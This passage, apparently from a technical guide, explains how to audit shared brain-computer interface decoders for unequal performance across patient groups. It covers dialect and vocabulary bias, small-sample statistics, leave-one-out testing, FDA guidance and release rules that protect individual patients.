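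*Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (Patel, An and Chen, 2026) compared three models that predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Of the 187,694 patients, 77.9% were White, 9.8% were Black and 3.0% were Asian, yet all three models predicted best for Black patients. Patel and colleagues suggest that this is because Black patients developed heart failure more often (16% against 10% of White patients), which gave the models more cases per patient to learn from. For a BCI corpus, the number of usable attempts at the task may likewise be more informative than the number of people.

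The study also compared three models to test whether pretraining widens gaps. The first had a frozen encoder pretrained on about 1.5 million unlabelled ECGs, the second had the same design but no pretraining, and the third was a much smaller conventional network. The researchers scored each with the C-index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

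| Model | Overall C-index | Largest gap between racial groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, frozen encoder | 0.791 | 0.028 |
| Same design, no pretraining | 0.789 | 0.055 |
| Smaller conventional network | 0.800 | 0.050 |

The pretrained model had the smallest gap between the three racial groups, but the conventional network was more accurate for all of them. A developer who chose the pretrained model to minimize the gap would have given every group worse predictions.

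Patel and colleagues did not test whether the differences between the gaps were statistically significant, and the Asian group was fairly small. They also trained the other two models in full while keeping the pretrained encoder frozen, so pretraining may not be the only reason for the smaller gap. The study is indirect evidence against the assumption that pretraining always makes a model less fair. An auditor should look at each group's accuracy as well as the difference between groups.

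### Language models that favour some words and speakers

A speech decoder can disadvantage someone whose brain signals it reads perfectly well. In simplified form, the decoder chooses the words W with the highest score:

score(W) = log P(S | W) + λ log P(W)

S is the recorded signal. The first term measures how well the signal fits the words, and the second measures how common the words are in the text that trained the language model. The number λ sets how much the second term counts.

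Suppose a patient tries to say the Irish name Niamh, pronounced "Neev", and the signal fits it three times as well as it fits "need". If the language model rates "need" as 50 times more likely at that point in the sentence, and λ is 1, the decoder scores "need" about 17 times higher than the name. If the name isn't in the vocabulary, like the medicines in the earlier example, P(W) is zero and the decoder can never output it. Harrell's word list covers nearly all common English, but any fixed list may omit a carer's surname, a village or a word from the patient's other language.

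A lower λ would help with rare names but let more wrong sounds through elsewhere. A developer who tunes λ on a set of test sentences will get the value that suits the people and topics in those sentences.

Dialect can cause errors earlier in the process, when the training data is labelled. Harrell's decoder outputs American English phonemes, and training such a decoder requires a phoneme label for each sound in a prompted sentence. A patient from Glasgow or Lagos may attempt some of those sounds differently, so labels based on American pronunciation would not match the attempted speech. The language model could also replace the patient's grammar with standard English.

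Other languages need larger changes. A decoder for Mandarin would have to recover tone, which the English phoneme set does not represent.

This route follows from how the software works, but the existing speech results cannot show how large the effect is in patients, because T12 and Harrell both attempt American English. An auditor can estimate it without involving a patient. The developer could simulate the encoder's output for sentences with different names and dialects, add phoneme errors at the same rate to each, and count the wrong words in the decoded text. If the word error rate is much higher for some sentences than for others, the language stage is responsible.

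Adding a missing name to a personal word list would put it in the vocabulary, which training the encoder on more of the patient's brain recordings would not do. The patient's family could supply the list before surgery.

### Tests that share the corpus's gaps

A developer would probably notice these problems if the test set included enough of the people affected. But the test patients often come from the same trials as the training data, so the same groups are missing from both.

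The developer may then choose the wrong model. Suppose model 1 has a word error rate of 4% for the majority and 20% for a minority who make up a tenth of the test set. Model 2 has rates of 5% and 12%. Model 1 has the better average, 5.6% against 5.7%, so the developer selects it, and it gets 20% of the minority's words wrong instead of 12%. If the test set has no one from the minority, model 1's lead looks larger, at 4% against 5%.

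Testing a model on independent data can reveal errors that the original data did not. In *Analysing race and sex bias in brain age prediction*, Piçarra and Glocker (2023) trained a model on 1,215 brain scans from two collections and tested it on 42,786 from a third, UK Biobank. They found significant differences in error between Black and White, Black and Asian, and male and female participants. This evidence is again indirect. BCI developers cannot recruit that many implant users, but they can at least test on patients from a hospital that contributed no data to the corpus.

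"Held-out" can also mean several things. *From Functional Nanomaterials to Trustworthy Wearable Sensing Systems*, a review of wearable sensors, recommends separate tests for a new user, a new session, a new task and a move from healthy people to patients. A shared decoder could pass the new-user test with epilepsy patients who speak normally and still fail with someone who has ALS.

The choice of measure can hide a gap or create one. In *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection Using EEG Data*, Kwok, Cheong and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of neural network on three datasets, each with 53 to 121 people. Before they tried to correct any bias, accuracy for the sex with fewer participants was 0.93 to 1.15 times accuracy for the other, within the 0.8 to 1.2 range they treated as acceptable.

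Other measures suggested bias. One compares how often a network labels women and men as depressed. In one dataset, a network labeled women as depressed 1.32 times as often as men. But depression was 1.35 times as common among the women in that dataset (13 of 21) as among the men (17 of 37), so a network that made no errors would also have failed this measure.

A stricter measure, equalised odds, also compares the groups' error rates among people with the same diagnosis. It was infinite in three cases, including one where the network was 99.5% accurate. The ratio becomes infinite when the group in the denominator has no errors, which happens easily in small datasets with few errors overall.

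Kwok and colleagues also tried five ways of reducing bias, with inconsistent results. One method brought the infinite ratio of the network with 99.5% accuracy down to 0.795, almost within the acceptable range, but cut its accuracy to 85.6%. The study concerns diagnosis, so it is indirect evidence about BCIs. Its main lesson for an auditor is to choose a measure before seeing the results, and to choose one that matters to patients, such as wrong words or failed selections.

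Decoders that trigger an action also need their thresholds checked. *A4-MR* found that its model separated healthy from ill people about equally well at all ages, but that a single cut-off score did not work equally well for every age group. A BCI that clicks a mouse whenever a score passes a fixed threshold could similarly produce more accidental clicks for older users, even if their signals are just as easy to decode.

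### A decoder tested on people it was not trained on

A wristband from Meta is the best-measured interface built to work for new users without calibration. It reads the electrical activity of muscles at the wrist, not brain signals. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes separate models for three tasks. The training data came from 162 people for wrist movements, 4,900 for finger and thumb gestures, and 6,627 for handwriting, in which users write with an imaginary pen.

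Differences between people were large. In one experiment, the researchers trained a separate gesture model for each of 100 people and tested each model on everyone else. For 98% of them, their own model worked best. The researchers also looked for clusters of similar people who could share a model, but found no obvious ones. This suggests that sex or age alone would be a poor guide to which model suits a person, at least for muscle signals.

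Errors fell steadily as the training data grew to include more people. When trained on the largest datasets, the gesture and handwriting models classified more than 90% of examples correctly for people who had contributed no training data. In live tests, 20 new users of the handwriting model wrote at a median of 20.9 words a minute. Every new user completed every trial, though supervisors had to coach some of them.

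Kaifosh and Reardon then personalised the handwriting model for 40 other people, using up to 20 minutes of each person's data. When the model had been pretrained on about 6,400 people, the full 20 minutes reduced the median error rate by 16%. People with the highest error rates tended to gain the most. One of them wrote "how's life treating you?", which the general model decoded as "huw'sifekrentins gou?" and the personalised one as "how s life treating gou?". Personalisation helped 88% of the 40. Results stayed the same or got worse for the other five or so, mostly people for whom the general model already worked well.

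Implanted BCIs are much closer to the smallest version of this experiment. When the pretraining corpus had only 25 people, 20 minutes of a new user's own data improved the model as much as 14,000 additional minutes from others. With 200 people, those 14,000 minutes helped only as much as about one minute of the user's own data. Implant developers have data from far fewer than 200 people, so they should expect to rely heavily on each patient's calibration for some time.

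*SplashNet* (2025), a paper on typing from muscle signals, cites an estimate that a typing decoder would need training data from about 1,000 people to work well for new users straight away. That is several times the number of people who have an implanted BCI.

The researchers in the wristband study recorded participants' age, gender, height, body mass index and wrist size, but the main results pool everyone and so don't show which groups do worse. The people in the training data were also able-bodied. Kaifosh and Reardon say it is unclear whether the models will work for people with motor disabilities, though they call early work promising.

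### Whether fine-tuning closes the gap

Developers may argue that an unbalanced corpus doesn't matter, because they fine-tune the decoder for each patient. This can be true if fine-tuning can change the right part of the model and the patient can supply enough data.

In the cursor example, a patient from group B starts with a weight of 1.1 and needs 2. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the weight on n examples from that patient but holds it close to the shared value, to avoid fitting noise. If this pull is as strong as k examples, the weight becomes

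w_n = (nb + kw*) / (n + k)

With k at 50, the patient from group B needs 175 examples for the cursor's speed to be within 10% of correct, or about 44 minutes of calibration at four attempts a minute. A patient from group A is within 10% from the start. Both could eventually have equally good decoders, so comparing only their final accuracy would show almost no gap. An auditor should therefore also compare the time to reach a given accuracy.

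Muscle-signal studies show that a user's own data can make a decoder much more accurate. In *Typing Reinvented* (2025), the original typing model got 55.4% of characters wrong for new users and 10.9% wrong after personalisation. *Personalising a Cross-User Surface Electromyography Encoder Under a Small Calibration Budget* (2026) compares fine-tuning all of a gesture decoder's weights with prototypical adaptation, which typically leaves the encoder unchanged and matches new signals to an average example of each gesture. Full fine-tuning was more accurate for all 67 people in two of the datasets, and for nine or ten of the ten people in a third, depending on how much data they provided. Accuracy still varied widely between people afterwards.

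A frozen encoder can make a gap permanent. Suppose an encoder adds the signals from two electrodes and passes on only the sum, because the sum was enough for most people in the corpus. A new patient produces the signals (1, 0) when trying to move left and (0, 1) when trying to move right. Both add up to 1, so the encoder outputs the same value for both movements, and no layer placed after it can be trained to tell them apart.

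An adapter placed before the encoder could solve this problem by reversing the sign of the second signal. The sums would then be 1 for left and −1 for right. But if the patient also needed the original sum, perhaps to control speed, the encoder would still pass on only one number when the decoder needed two. The developer would then have to fine-tune or replace the encoder. BrainWhisperer's adapters sit before its encoder, while MAPA's developers fitted only a layer after theirs, so MAPA's design offers less protection to a patient with unusual signals.

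The developer can test whether a frozen encoder is the obstacle by fine-tuning a copy of the whole model on the patient's existing recordings and comparing the two versions on held-out sentences. A large improvement would suggest that the encoder was discarding information needed to decode the patient's signals. If neither version works well, the signals may be too noisy, or the patient may not have provided enough data.

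Collecting more data is harder for some patients than for others. Harrell needs at most 20 prompted sentences in the morning. The hypothetical patient from group B would need almost nine times as many. Someone with advanced ALS may manage only a few minutes before needing a rest. At ten minutes a day, 44 minutes of calibration would take five days, and the signals could drift in the meantime.

Fatigue may also make the data worse. *SplashNet* lists it among the things that change a person's muscle signals for the same action. If brain signals change in a similar way, training examples recorded at the end of a long session may not match the patient's signals the next morning.

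A tired patient may also skip a word or stop trying, and the software would still label the signal with the full prompted sentence. Meta's researchers could check for this in some sessions because participants wrote on a touch-sensitive surface, which showed that they wrote about 98% of the prompted characters. Such a surface cannot record what a patient who cannot move was attempting to write.

The review of wearable sensors recommends that researchers report the minutes of calibration, the number of labelled examples and the number of sessions, and write "not reported" for anything missing. For a BCI, the developer should also record how often patients stopped early and why. Patients who stopped after ten minutes should stay in the results with the accuracy they had reached, because leaving them out would remove the people for whom fine-tuning had worked least well.

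## Measuring unequal performance when there are few patients

A subgroup audit compares a decoder's performance between groups of patients, such as women and men, or people with ALS and people with spinal cord injuries. An auditor of a common drug could compare thousands of people, but a BCI company may have 30 patients, six of them women. With so few patients, a standard statistical test could easily miss a decoder that fails women several times as often as men. Auditors can partly make up for this by choosing outcomes carefully and learning as much as possible from each patient.

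### Choosing what to measure

BCI researchers have measured how well the decoder performs more often than how it affects the patient's life. In their 2025 review of 112 studies, Dohle and colleagues found that about 70% reported decoding performance, but only 18% reported a clinical outcome such as hand function or quality of life.

Speech decoders are usually measured by word error rate. The auditor should calculate this rate for each patient and then average across patients, because otherwise the patients who speak most dominate the result. Suppose a decoder gets 3% of one patient's 9,000 words wrong and 20% of another patient's 1,000 words. Pooling all the words gives an error rate of 4.7%, while averaging the two patients' rates gives 11.5%.

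The choice of test words also affects measured performance. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) shows that word error rate can overstate how much of what a user wants to say gets through if researchers calculate it only over words the system supports. If 30% of the words a patient wants to say are outside the vocabulary, a decoder with 95% accuracy on the rest conveys at most about 67% of the patient's intended words. The paper proposes a measure that compares the information a decoder conveys with everything the user might want to say. The result depends on what the auditor assumes about the user, so a patient who often uses names or a second language may need a separate calculation.

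*The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026) describes a contest to decode words from the brain activity of people listening to speech. Prizes depended on 50 words that occur often in the recordings, such as "the" and "very". The organisers also scored entries on a list that other researchers had developed with patients, which includes "nurse", "thirsty" and "help". The recordings were made largely while people listened to Sherlock Holmes stories, and they contain too few examples of some words on the patients' list. Only 13 words appear on both lists, so a decoder could win without being good at the words a patient needs most.

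For cursor control, developers often report bits per second:

B = log₂(N − 1) × max(C − I, 0) / t

N is the number of targets on the screen, C and I are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and t is the time in seconds. With 36 targets, a patient who makes 30 correct and 3 incorrect selections in a minute scores 2.3. A patient who makes 15 correct and 15 incorrect selections scores zero, the same as a patient whose decoder made no selections, so the auditor should keep the counts as well as the score.

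An audit should measure calibration time as the time the decoder takes to reach an accuracy fixed in advance, and it should include patients whose decoders never reach it. Suppose four patients take 5, 8, 10 and 12 minutes, and a fifth gives up after 20. The average for the four who succeeded is under nine minutes, but it leaves out the fifth. The median for all five is ten minutes, however long the fifth would have needed.

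The auditor should also count days without a usable decoder. A patient whose decoder fails completely produces no words, so the failure isn't counted in the word error rate. A company's average error rate could therefore fall if its decoder stopped working on difficult days.

For each of these outcomes, the auditor should report the worst patient's result beside the mean. But the auditor shouldn't directly compare the worst result among women with the worst among men if the groups differ in size. With six women and 24 men, the worst result overall has an 80% chance of belonging to a man even if there is no real difference between the groups.

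### The average and best case of Brain2Qwerty v2

Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 is a good test of how much a reader can learn from an average and a best case. It decodes typed sentences using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and requires no surgery. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences.

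The paper's abstract gives an average word error rate of 39%. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) adds that the best participant had 78% of words right, an error rate of about 22%. The other eight participants must therefore have averaged about 41%. But the worst of them could have had any error rate from 41% to 100% or more, since extra words can push the rate above 100%. If that participant's rate was 100%, the remaining seven averaged about 33%, and both reported figures would be the same.

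Neither the abstract nor the announcement gives the worst participant's error rate, the spread across the nine participants, or anyone's age or sex. *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, in The Decoder, reports large differences between participants and gives one example from the worst participant, who typed "cars are not allowed on this road". The software produced "had she not fallen down the stairs".

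A language model that turns weak signals into fluent sentences can cause this kind of error, and it also affects which version looks better. The Decoder compares v2 with the previous version's method, which corrects letters using common letter sequences. v2 got fewer words wrong (39% against 43%) but more characters wrong (31% against 26%). As with BrainWhisperer, an auditor needs both rates for every participant, since the people with the weakest signals may gain least from the language model.

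*Text Without Typing* gives a median word error rate of 47.8% for the jointly trained system, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 39%. If this median is right, at least five of the nine people had error rates of 47.8% or more. Nobody did better than 22%, so the average could not be below 36.3%. For it to be 39%, four people would have to be close to the best result and most of the others close to the median. That is possible but unlikely. More probably, the median comes from a different version of the system or a different set of test sentences.

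Accounts differ slightly even on the best participant's results. Meta states that more than half of that person's sentences had at most one wrong word, while The Decoder reports 47%.

The first version of Brain2Qwerty was studied in 35 healthy volunteers. Frontier's summary of that study, *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (2026), gives character error rates of 18% for the best participant, 29% on average and 47% for the weakest. Meta's partner is releasing the recordings from this version, which will let outsiders calculate results by person. The June announcement offers training code but no recordings for v2, so an auditor would need to get the nine individual results from the full paper or from Meta.

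All nine volunteers were healthy and made real typing movements, so even a complete table of their results would not show how well the system works for people with paralysis, or whether it works equally well for different groups of patients.

### No failures among six women

Suppose that none of a company's 30 patients loses the use of the decoder in its first year. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate is u and patients fail independently, the chance of seeing no failures among n patients is (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of u that makes this chance 5%:

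u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Patients, none with a failure | 95% upper limit on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |

If the decoder has not failed for any of 30 patients, its true failure rate could still plausibly be near 10%. If the group is only six women, the rate could plausibly be as high as 39%. The company could therefore truthfully report that no woman had lost the use of the decoder, even though it might later fail for about two in every five women.

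These limits are also too low if patients share a decoder. The formula treats 30 patients as 30 independent pieces of evidence, but for a fault in the shared decoder they are closer to one.

Now suppose that the decoder fails for two of the six women and one of the 24 men. The rates are 33% and 4%, an eightfold difference. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if sex made no difference. There are 4,060 ways to choose three people from 30, and 380 of them include at least two of the six women. The p-value is 380/4,060, or about 0.09, so the difference is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

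The audit is too small to show that the decoder works equally well for both sexes. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 4% to 78% for women and 0.1% to 21% for men. If the true rates were one in three for women and one in 24 for men, an eightfold difference, an audit of this size would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 42% of the time.

The test result also depends heavily on individual patients. If the decoder had not failed for the one man, the p-value would be 0.03. With twice as many patients and the same failure rates, it would be 0.01.

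Having few patients can also hide benefits. Tang and colleagues tested whether their pretrained encoder, MAPA, improved on a simple linear decoder, using a test that randomly swaps the two decoders' results within each person. In the comparison across people, MAPA did better for all five, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With five people, the lowest p-value this test can give is 1/32, or about 0.03, before any correction for running several tests. With only the two people kept out of pretraining, it would be 0.25.

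To support a claim of equal performance, a developer should first state the largest gap that patients could accept, then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies below that limit. If the limit were ten percentage points for the gap in failure rates, data from six women would not be enough, even if none of their decoders failed.

Testing many comparisons can also produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The auditor should therefore name a few main comparisons in advance. For these, the threshold for requiring the company to investigate should depend on the size of the gap and the harm it could do. If two women cannot call for help, the company should investigate even at p = 0.09, because an investigation may take engineers only a few days and missing a real fault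 could do much more harm.

### Holding out one patient at a time

Leave-one-participant-out testing makes better use of a small group. The developer trains the shared decoder on everyone except one person, tests it on that person, and repeats this for each person. A company with 30 patients gets 30 results, each from someone the decoder had not been trained on.

Auditors should test the decoder on each patient twice, once without calibration and once after a fixed amount, such as 100 sentences. Even a good design may fail completely without calibration. *A high-precision synchronization and centroid-based framework for single-trial decoding of perceived natural speech* describes an EEG decoder that beat chance for every participant when trained on that person's own data, but did no better than chance on people it had not trained on.

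*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, describes a decoder trained jointly on six people with ALS or stroke. After calibration on fewer than 200 sentences from a held-out user, the decoder reached a word error rate below 7% for that person. This is among the most encouraging results so far for shared speech decoders, and the study includes more implant users than those of T12 and Harrell. But results from a single held-out user cannot show how performance varies between people.

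The held-out person must have no influence on the model. If the same participant appears in two source datasets under different codes, removing the data under one code leaves the rest in the training data. Developers can also leak information by using a held-out patient's results to choose the size of the network or the weight given to the language model.

Retraining a model once for each patient may take too much computing time. The largest version of NDT3, the movement decoder from Ye and colleagues, took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so 30 repeats would take 600,000. A developer could instead leave out five patients at a time and train only six models. Each would learn from fewer patients than the final product, so the results might slightly underestimate the product's performance. Results for rare groups need similar care because, if a corpus includes only two women, the model tested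 on one has learned from only one other woman.

### Many sessions from few people

Patients with implants can provide hundreds of sessions, and a developer may be tempted to treat each session as another data point. The extra sessions help much less than extra patients. The variance of a group's average is

V = B/N + W/(Nm)

B is the variance between patients, W is the variance between one patient's sessions, N is the number of patients and m is the number of sessions from each. Recording more sessions per patient shrinks only the second term.

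Suppose word error rates differ between patients with a standard deviation of six percentage points and between one patient's sessions with a standard deviation of four. B is then 36 and W is 16. With one session from each of six patients, the average has a standard error of 2.9 points. Recording 100 sessions from each of them reduces it only to 2.5. One session from each of 24 patients reduces it to 1.5, using 24 sessions in total instead of 600.

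Treating the 600 sessions as 600 independent people would give a standard error of 0.3 points, about eight times too small, and would make almost any gap between groups look significant. Similarly, Harrell's 183,060 sentences, though extremely informative about Harrell, are a sample of one person.

Repeated sessions are still useful for showing whether a patient's poor result came from a bad day or a lasting problem, and whether the decoder drifts faster for some people than for others. A patient with a lasting problem needs help whether or not her group also does badly.

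### Partly pooling the estimates

A small group's own average is noisy, while the average for all patients may hide the group's problem. A hierarchical model combines them:

estimate = kȳ + (1 − k)μ, where k = G/(G + B/n)

Here ȳ is the group's own average, μ is the average for all patients, n is the number of patients in the group, B is again the variance between patients, and G is the variance between groups. This simple version assumes each patient has enough sessions to make the variance between sessions negligible. When n is small, k is close to zero and the estimate is close to μ. As n grows, the group's own results get more weight.

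Suppose the average word error rate is 6% for all patients and 12% for the six women, with B at 36 and G at 9. Then k is 0.6 and the estimate for women is 9.6%. For a group of two with the same 12% average, k is a third and the estimate is 8%.

On average these estimates are more accurate than the raw figures, because extreme results in tiny groups are often partly luck. But they can also shrink a real gap. The result depends on G, and an auditor comparing only two groups has almost no data to estimate G from. With G at 1, the model would put the women's error rate at 6.9%, which might seem acceptable, but with G at 100 it would put it at 11.7%. A developer could make a gap nearly disappear by assuming in advance that groups hardly differ.

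The auditor should therefore report the raw average, the pooled estimate and its interval, and repeat the calculation with several values of G. If the conclusion changes, the data are too weak to settle the question.

### Removing or adding a group's recordings

Retraining can show whether the corpus contributes to a gap. The developer holds out one woman's recordings, trains one model with the other women's recordings and another without them, and tests both on hers. After repeating this for every woman, the developer compares average performance with and without the other women's recordings.

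This test needs a control, because removing any data may make a decoder worse. Suppose the women's average error rate is 10% with the full corpus and 14% without other women's recordings. If removing recordings from the same number of men, with the same total hours, raises it to 11%, then about one point of the increase comes from having less data and three from the missing recordings being women's. The developer should also retrain each model from several random starting points, since two runs on identical data can give different results.

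The control matters most when one person has far more recordings than the others. *LibriBrain100* (2026) describes MEG recordings of 33 people listening to speech. According to *The 2026 PNPL Competition*, one of them heard all the Sherlock Holmes stories, 30 podcast stories and two other collections of speech. The other 32 heard only the parts that an earlier version of the dataset had set aside for validation and testing. If a developer removed the first person's recordings and the decoder got worse, the cause could simply be the loss of so much data.

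Adding recordings is the more useful experiment if the company can recruit. If two more women join and the error rate for the other women falls, that is evidence that recruiting more women would help. If the error rate stays the same, the problem may be in the adapter, the language model or the signals.

### Comparing two decoders in the same patient

A shared decoder that works badly for someone may still work better than a decoder trained on that person alone. The developer can check this by running both decoders on the same recordings and subtracting one error rate from the other. Both error rates come from the same person, so age, diagnosis and implant cannot explain the difference.

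In most comparisons, shared decoders have done better than single-person decoders. *Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* describes a decoder trained on both T12's and Harrell's recordings that matched or beat decoders trained on one person. *Text Without Typing* reports that Brain2Qwerty v2 had a median word error rate of 47.8% when trained jointly and 66.5% when trained on each person alone. *From Neurons to Conversation* reports that joint training cut word errors by an average of 51.1% in a study of six implant users.

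None of these summary figures rules out harm to an individual. If 51.1% is the average of six individual reductions, five people's errors could have fallen by 70% while the sixth person's rose by 43%. The difference between two medians can also miss such harm, because the person in the middle of one ranking may not be in the middle of the other. The auditor should ask for the change in each patient's error rate and the number of patients whose rate rose.

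Tests on old recordings also leave out the patient's reactions. People adjust how they attempt a word or movement when they see what the decoder does with it, so a decoder that looks slightly worse on recordings might work better live. The developer should confirm the result live, switching between the decoders in random order over several days so that drift and fatigue affect both equally. Ideally, the patient should not know which one is running.

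A shared decoder can help every patient but help some more than others. If joint training cuts men's error rates from 10% to 5% and women's from 10% to 8%, both groups do better, but women now have a higher error rate than men. It would usually be right to keep the shared decoder and work on improving the women's results. If some patients do worse with it, the company can leave them on their own decoders.

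### Separating sex from diagnosis, age and implant

A difference in error rates between women and men may be due to their diagnoses. Suppose five of a company's six women have ALS and one has a spinal cord injury, while four of its 24 men have ALS and 20 have spinal cord injuries. If a cursor decoder gets 12% of selections wrong for everyone with ALS and 6% for everyone with a spinal cord injury, the women's average is 11% and the men's is 7%, even though the decoder works equally well for women and men with the same diagnosis. An auditor could discover this by comparing women and men within each diagnosis, but the comparison for spinal cord injury would include only one woman.

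Adding more traits soon makes such comparisons impossible. Two sexes, three diagnoses, three age bands and three types of implant make 54 combinations, but the company has only 30 patients, so at least 24 combinations have no patients. Statistical adjustment can estimate performance for those combinations only by making assumptions, such as that age has the same effect on people with ALS as on people with spinal cord injuries.

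Real trials have the same difficulty. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes two people who used an implant to type. One, who had a spinal cord injury and could still speak, reached 22 words a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. The other, who had ALS and could not speak, typed more slowly, so quoting only the first result would leave out the slower patient. The disease might explain the difference, but so might age, practice, electrode position or variation between people.

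The severity of a disease may matter more than its name. A team including Leigh Hochberg and Daniel Rubin decoded intended speech from a person with advanced ALS who was locked in and depended on a ventilator. According to an abstract reproduced by Blackrock Neurotech, which makes the Utah array, decoding was well above chance, but sentence accuracy was lower than in earlier participants, who could still vocalise and move their mouths. An audit that listed only "ALS" would average this person's results with those of people like Harrell and hide the difference. The auditor should record what each patient can still do, especially because those who can do least may depend most on the decoder.

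Confounding makes it harder to choose a remedy, but it doesn't excuse the gap. If the women in the example get worse service because most of them have ALS, the company should work on decoding for ALS, which would help the four men as well.

### A registry across companies

Some questions will need more patients than any one company has. Neuralink, Synchron and the Chinese developers have about 160 between them. If a fifth are women, a joint registry would contain about 32. No failures among those 32 would lower the upper limit on the failure rate for women from 39% to about 9%. But that limit would apply to the average across several products, and one company's decoder could still be much worse than the rest.

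For this reason, analysts should compare groups within each company before combining the results. Otherwise, if most of the women in the registry used the least accurate device, a gap between devices would look like a gap between the sexes. Each record would also need to include the decoder's version and use the same definitions of failure, calibration time and word error rate.

BrainGate's history shows why companies should agree on formats early. Hahn et al. pooled results from 14 people enrolled over 15 years but had recordings at the full 30,000 samples per second for only nine of them, and the missing recordings can't be made retroactively.

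A possible host for the registry already exists. Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people* mentions that the hospital group is convening a collaborative community for implantable BCIs. One of its research centres has a support agreement with eight companies, including Neuralink, Synchron and Precision Neuroscience. Those links could make competitors more willing to contribute, but independent people would need to be in charge of the analysis because the registry may embarrass some of the companies.

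### Reporting on one or two people

A line in a public table that reads "women with stroke: 1 patient, word error rate 15%" gives the medical result of one person, whom friends, carers or journalists may recognise. Deleting the line may not hide her result. If a company publishes an average error rate of 6.4% for all 30 patients and 6.1% for the 29 men, anyone can multiply and subtract to find that the one woman's rate is 15.1%.

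Merging small groups offers more protection but can hide the problem the audit is meant to detect. A category such as "all other diagnoses" might combine one person for whom the decoder works very well with another for whom it hardly works.

As with the corpus table, the company could share the full results in confidence, with codes in place of names, with an independent auditor, the ethics committee and the regulator. The public version would omit figures that identify someone, list the groups that were too small to report, and state whether the auditor found a problem in any of them. Patients should be able to see their own results and agree to have them published. Harrell has spoken openly about his implant, but a company cannot assume that other patients will want to.

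### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's most relevant document is its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The draft recommends testing a model on data that are independent of the training data and represent the people who will use the device. It also recommends that developers report performance, with confidence intervals, for relevant subgroups. These can be defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and the equipment that collected the data.

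The FDA finalised a separate guidance on implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation in May 2021, before companies began to pretrain decoders on recordings from many patients. It covers laboratory and animal testing and clinical trial design, so a developer would look mainly to the AI draft for advice on auditing a shared decoder. Anyone preparing an application in late 2026 should check whether the FDA has finalised the draft or revised either document, since the wording on subgroups may have changed.

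FDA guidance, draft or final, is not legally binding, so a company can propose another approach if it meets the underlying law. A trial with six women can't produce the narrow confidence intervals that reviewers see for software tested on thousands of scans. According to Dohle and colleagues, the FDA has also pointed out that implanted BCIs lack an appropriate outcome measure. Two companies may therefore report subgroup results that can't be compared.

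A company with few patients can give reviewers each patient's results under a code, the confidence interval for each group's failure rate, and the comparison with patient-specific decoders. For the six women with no failures, it should report "0 of 6, upper limit 39%" rather than "no difference between the sexes", and explain how it will collect more evidence as more women receive the implant.

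## Releasing and updating a shared decoder

An audit covers one version of a decoder, but developers keep updating their decoders. In a careful release, the developer freezes the new version, tests it on every patient's stored recordings, and then runs it silently beside the old one. A few patients use the new version before everyone else does, and the developer keeps the old one ready in case something goes wrong. Other software companies already work this way, but no BCI company appears to have published such a procedure, so the limits and patient numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

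### Freezing every part

The developer first fixes the contents of every shared component and gives the whole set one version number. The set includes the signal filters, the encoder, the language models, the word list and the code that fits patient adapters. It should also include any other file that can change what a patient's decoder produces, even if the file counts as configuration data, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did.

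Some designs have many such files. *MAS-BIT* (2026) describes a speech decoder in which several specialised models assess the brain signals and the likely speech sounds, and an "arbiter" combines their results. Changing only the arbiter could alter the sentences decoded for every patient.

Decoders that keep learning are harder to freeze. Karpowicz, Ye and colleagues describe test-time adaptation in *Few-shot Algorithms for Consistent Neural Decoding (FALCON) Benchmark*. During normal use, the software infers what the user meant and retrains on its own guesses. The developer can freeze the shared weights and the retraining method, but each patient's adapter will keep changing. The software should therefore save a dated copy of the adapter every day, with the version number of the encoder it fits.

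### Replaying each patient's recordings

In replay testing, the developer feeds a patient's stored brain recordings into the new version and compares the output with the sentences the patient was trying to say. The developer should keep some of every patient's recordings out of training for this test, including recent ones, since brain signals drift over time.

An auditor could test a BCI company's decoder on a server like the one the FALCON benchmark uses. Researchers submit a decoder to FALCON as a finished program, and the server feeds it recordings the researchers have never seen, one time step at a time, so the program cannot look ahead. FALCON reports the mean and standard deviation across sessions, but a release test also needs a separate result for each patient.

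Decoders that produce a voice directly also need to be tested with human listeners. The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) lists two results for one such decoder. Listeners who chose among six possible sentences were right 94% of the time, but listeners who wrote down what they heard typically got about 44% of the words wrong. A developer who used only the multiple-choice test could miss a large loss of clarity.

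### A better average that harms two patients

Suppose a company has 40 patients and a new encoder lowers their mean word error rate in replay from 8% to 6%. The average for 38 of them falls from 7.9% to 4.8%, but patient A's rate rises from 9% to 26% and patient B's from 11% to 30%. If errors occurred at random, patient B's chance of getting an eight-word sentence fully correct would drop from 39% to 6%.

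| Release rule | Result in this example | Does it block the release? |
|---|---|---|
| The mean error rate must fall | 8% to 6% | No |
| The improvement must be statistically significant | p is about 0.01 if the other 38 improve by similar amounts | No |
| At least 90% of patients must improve | 95% improve | No |
| No group's mean may rise | Depends on which groups A and B belong to | Sometimes |
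| No patient's rate may rise by more than five points | A rises by 17 points and B by 19 | Yes |
| No patient's rate may exceed 25% | A reaches 26% and B reaches 30% | Yes |

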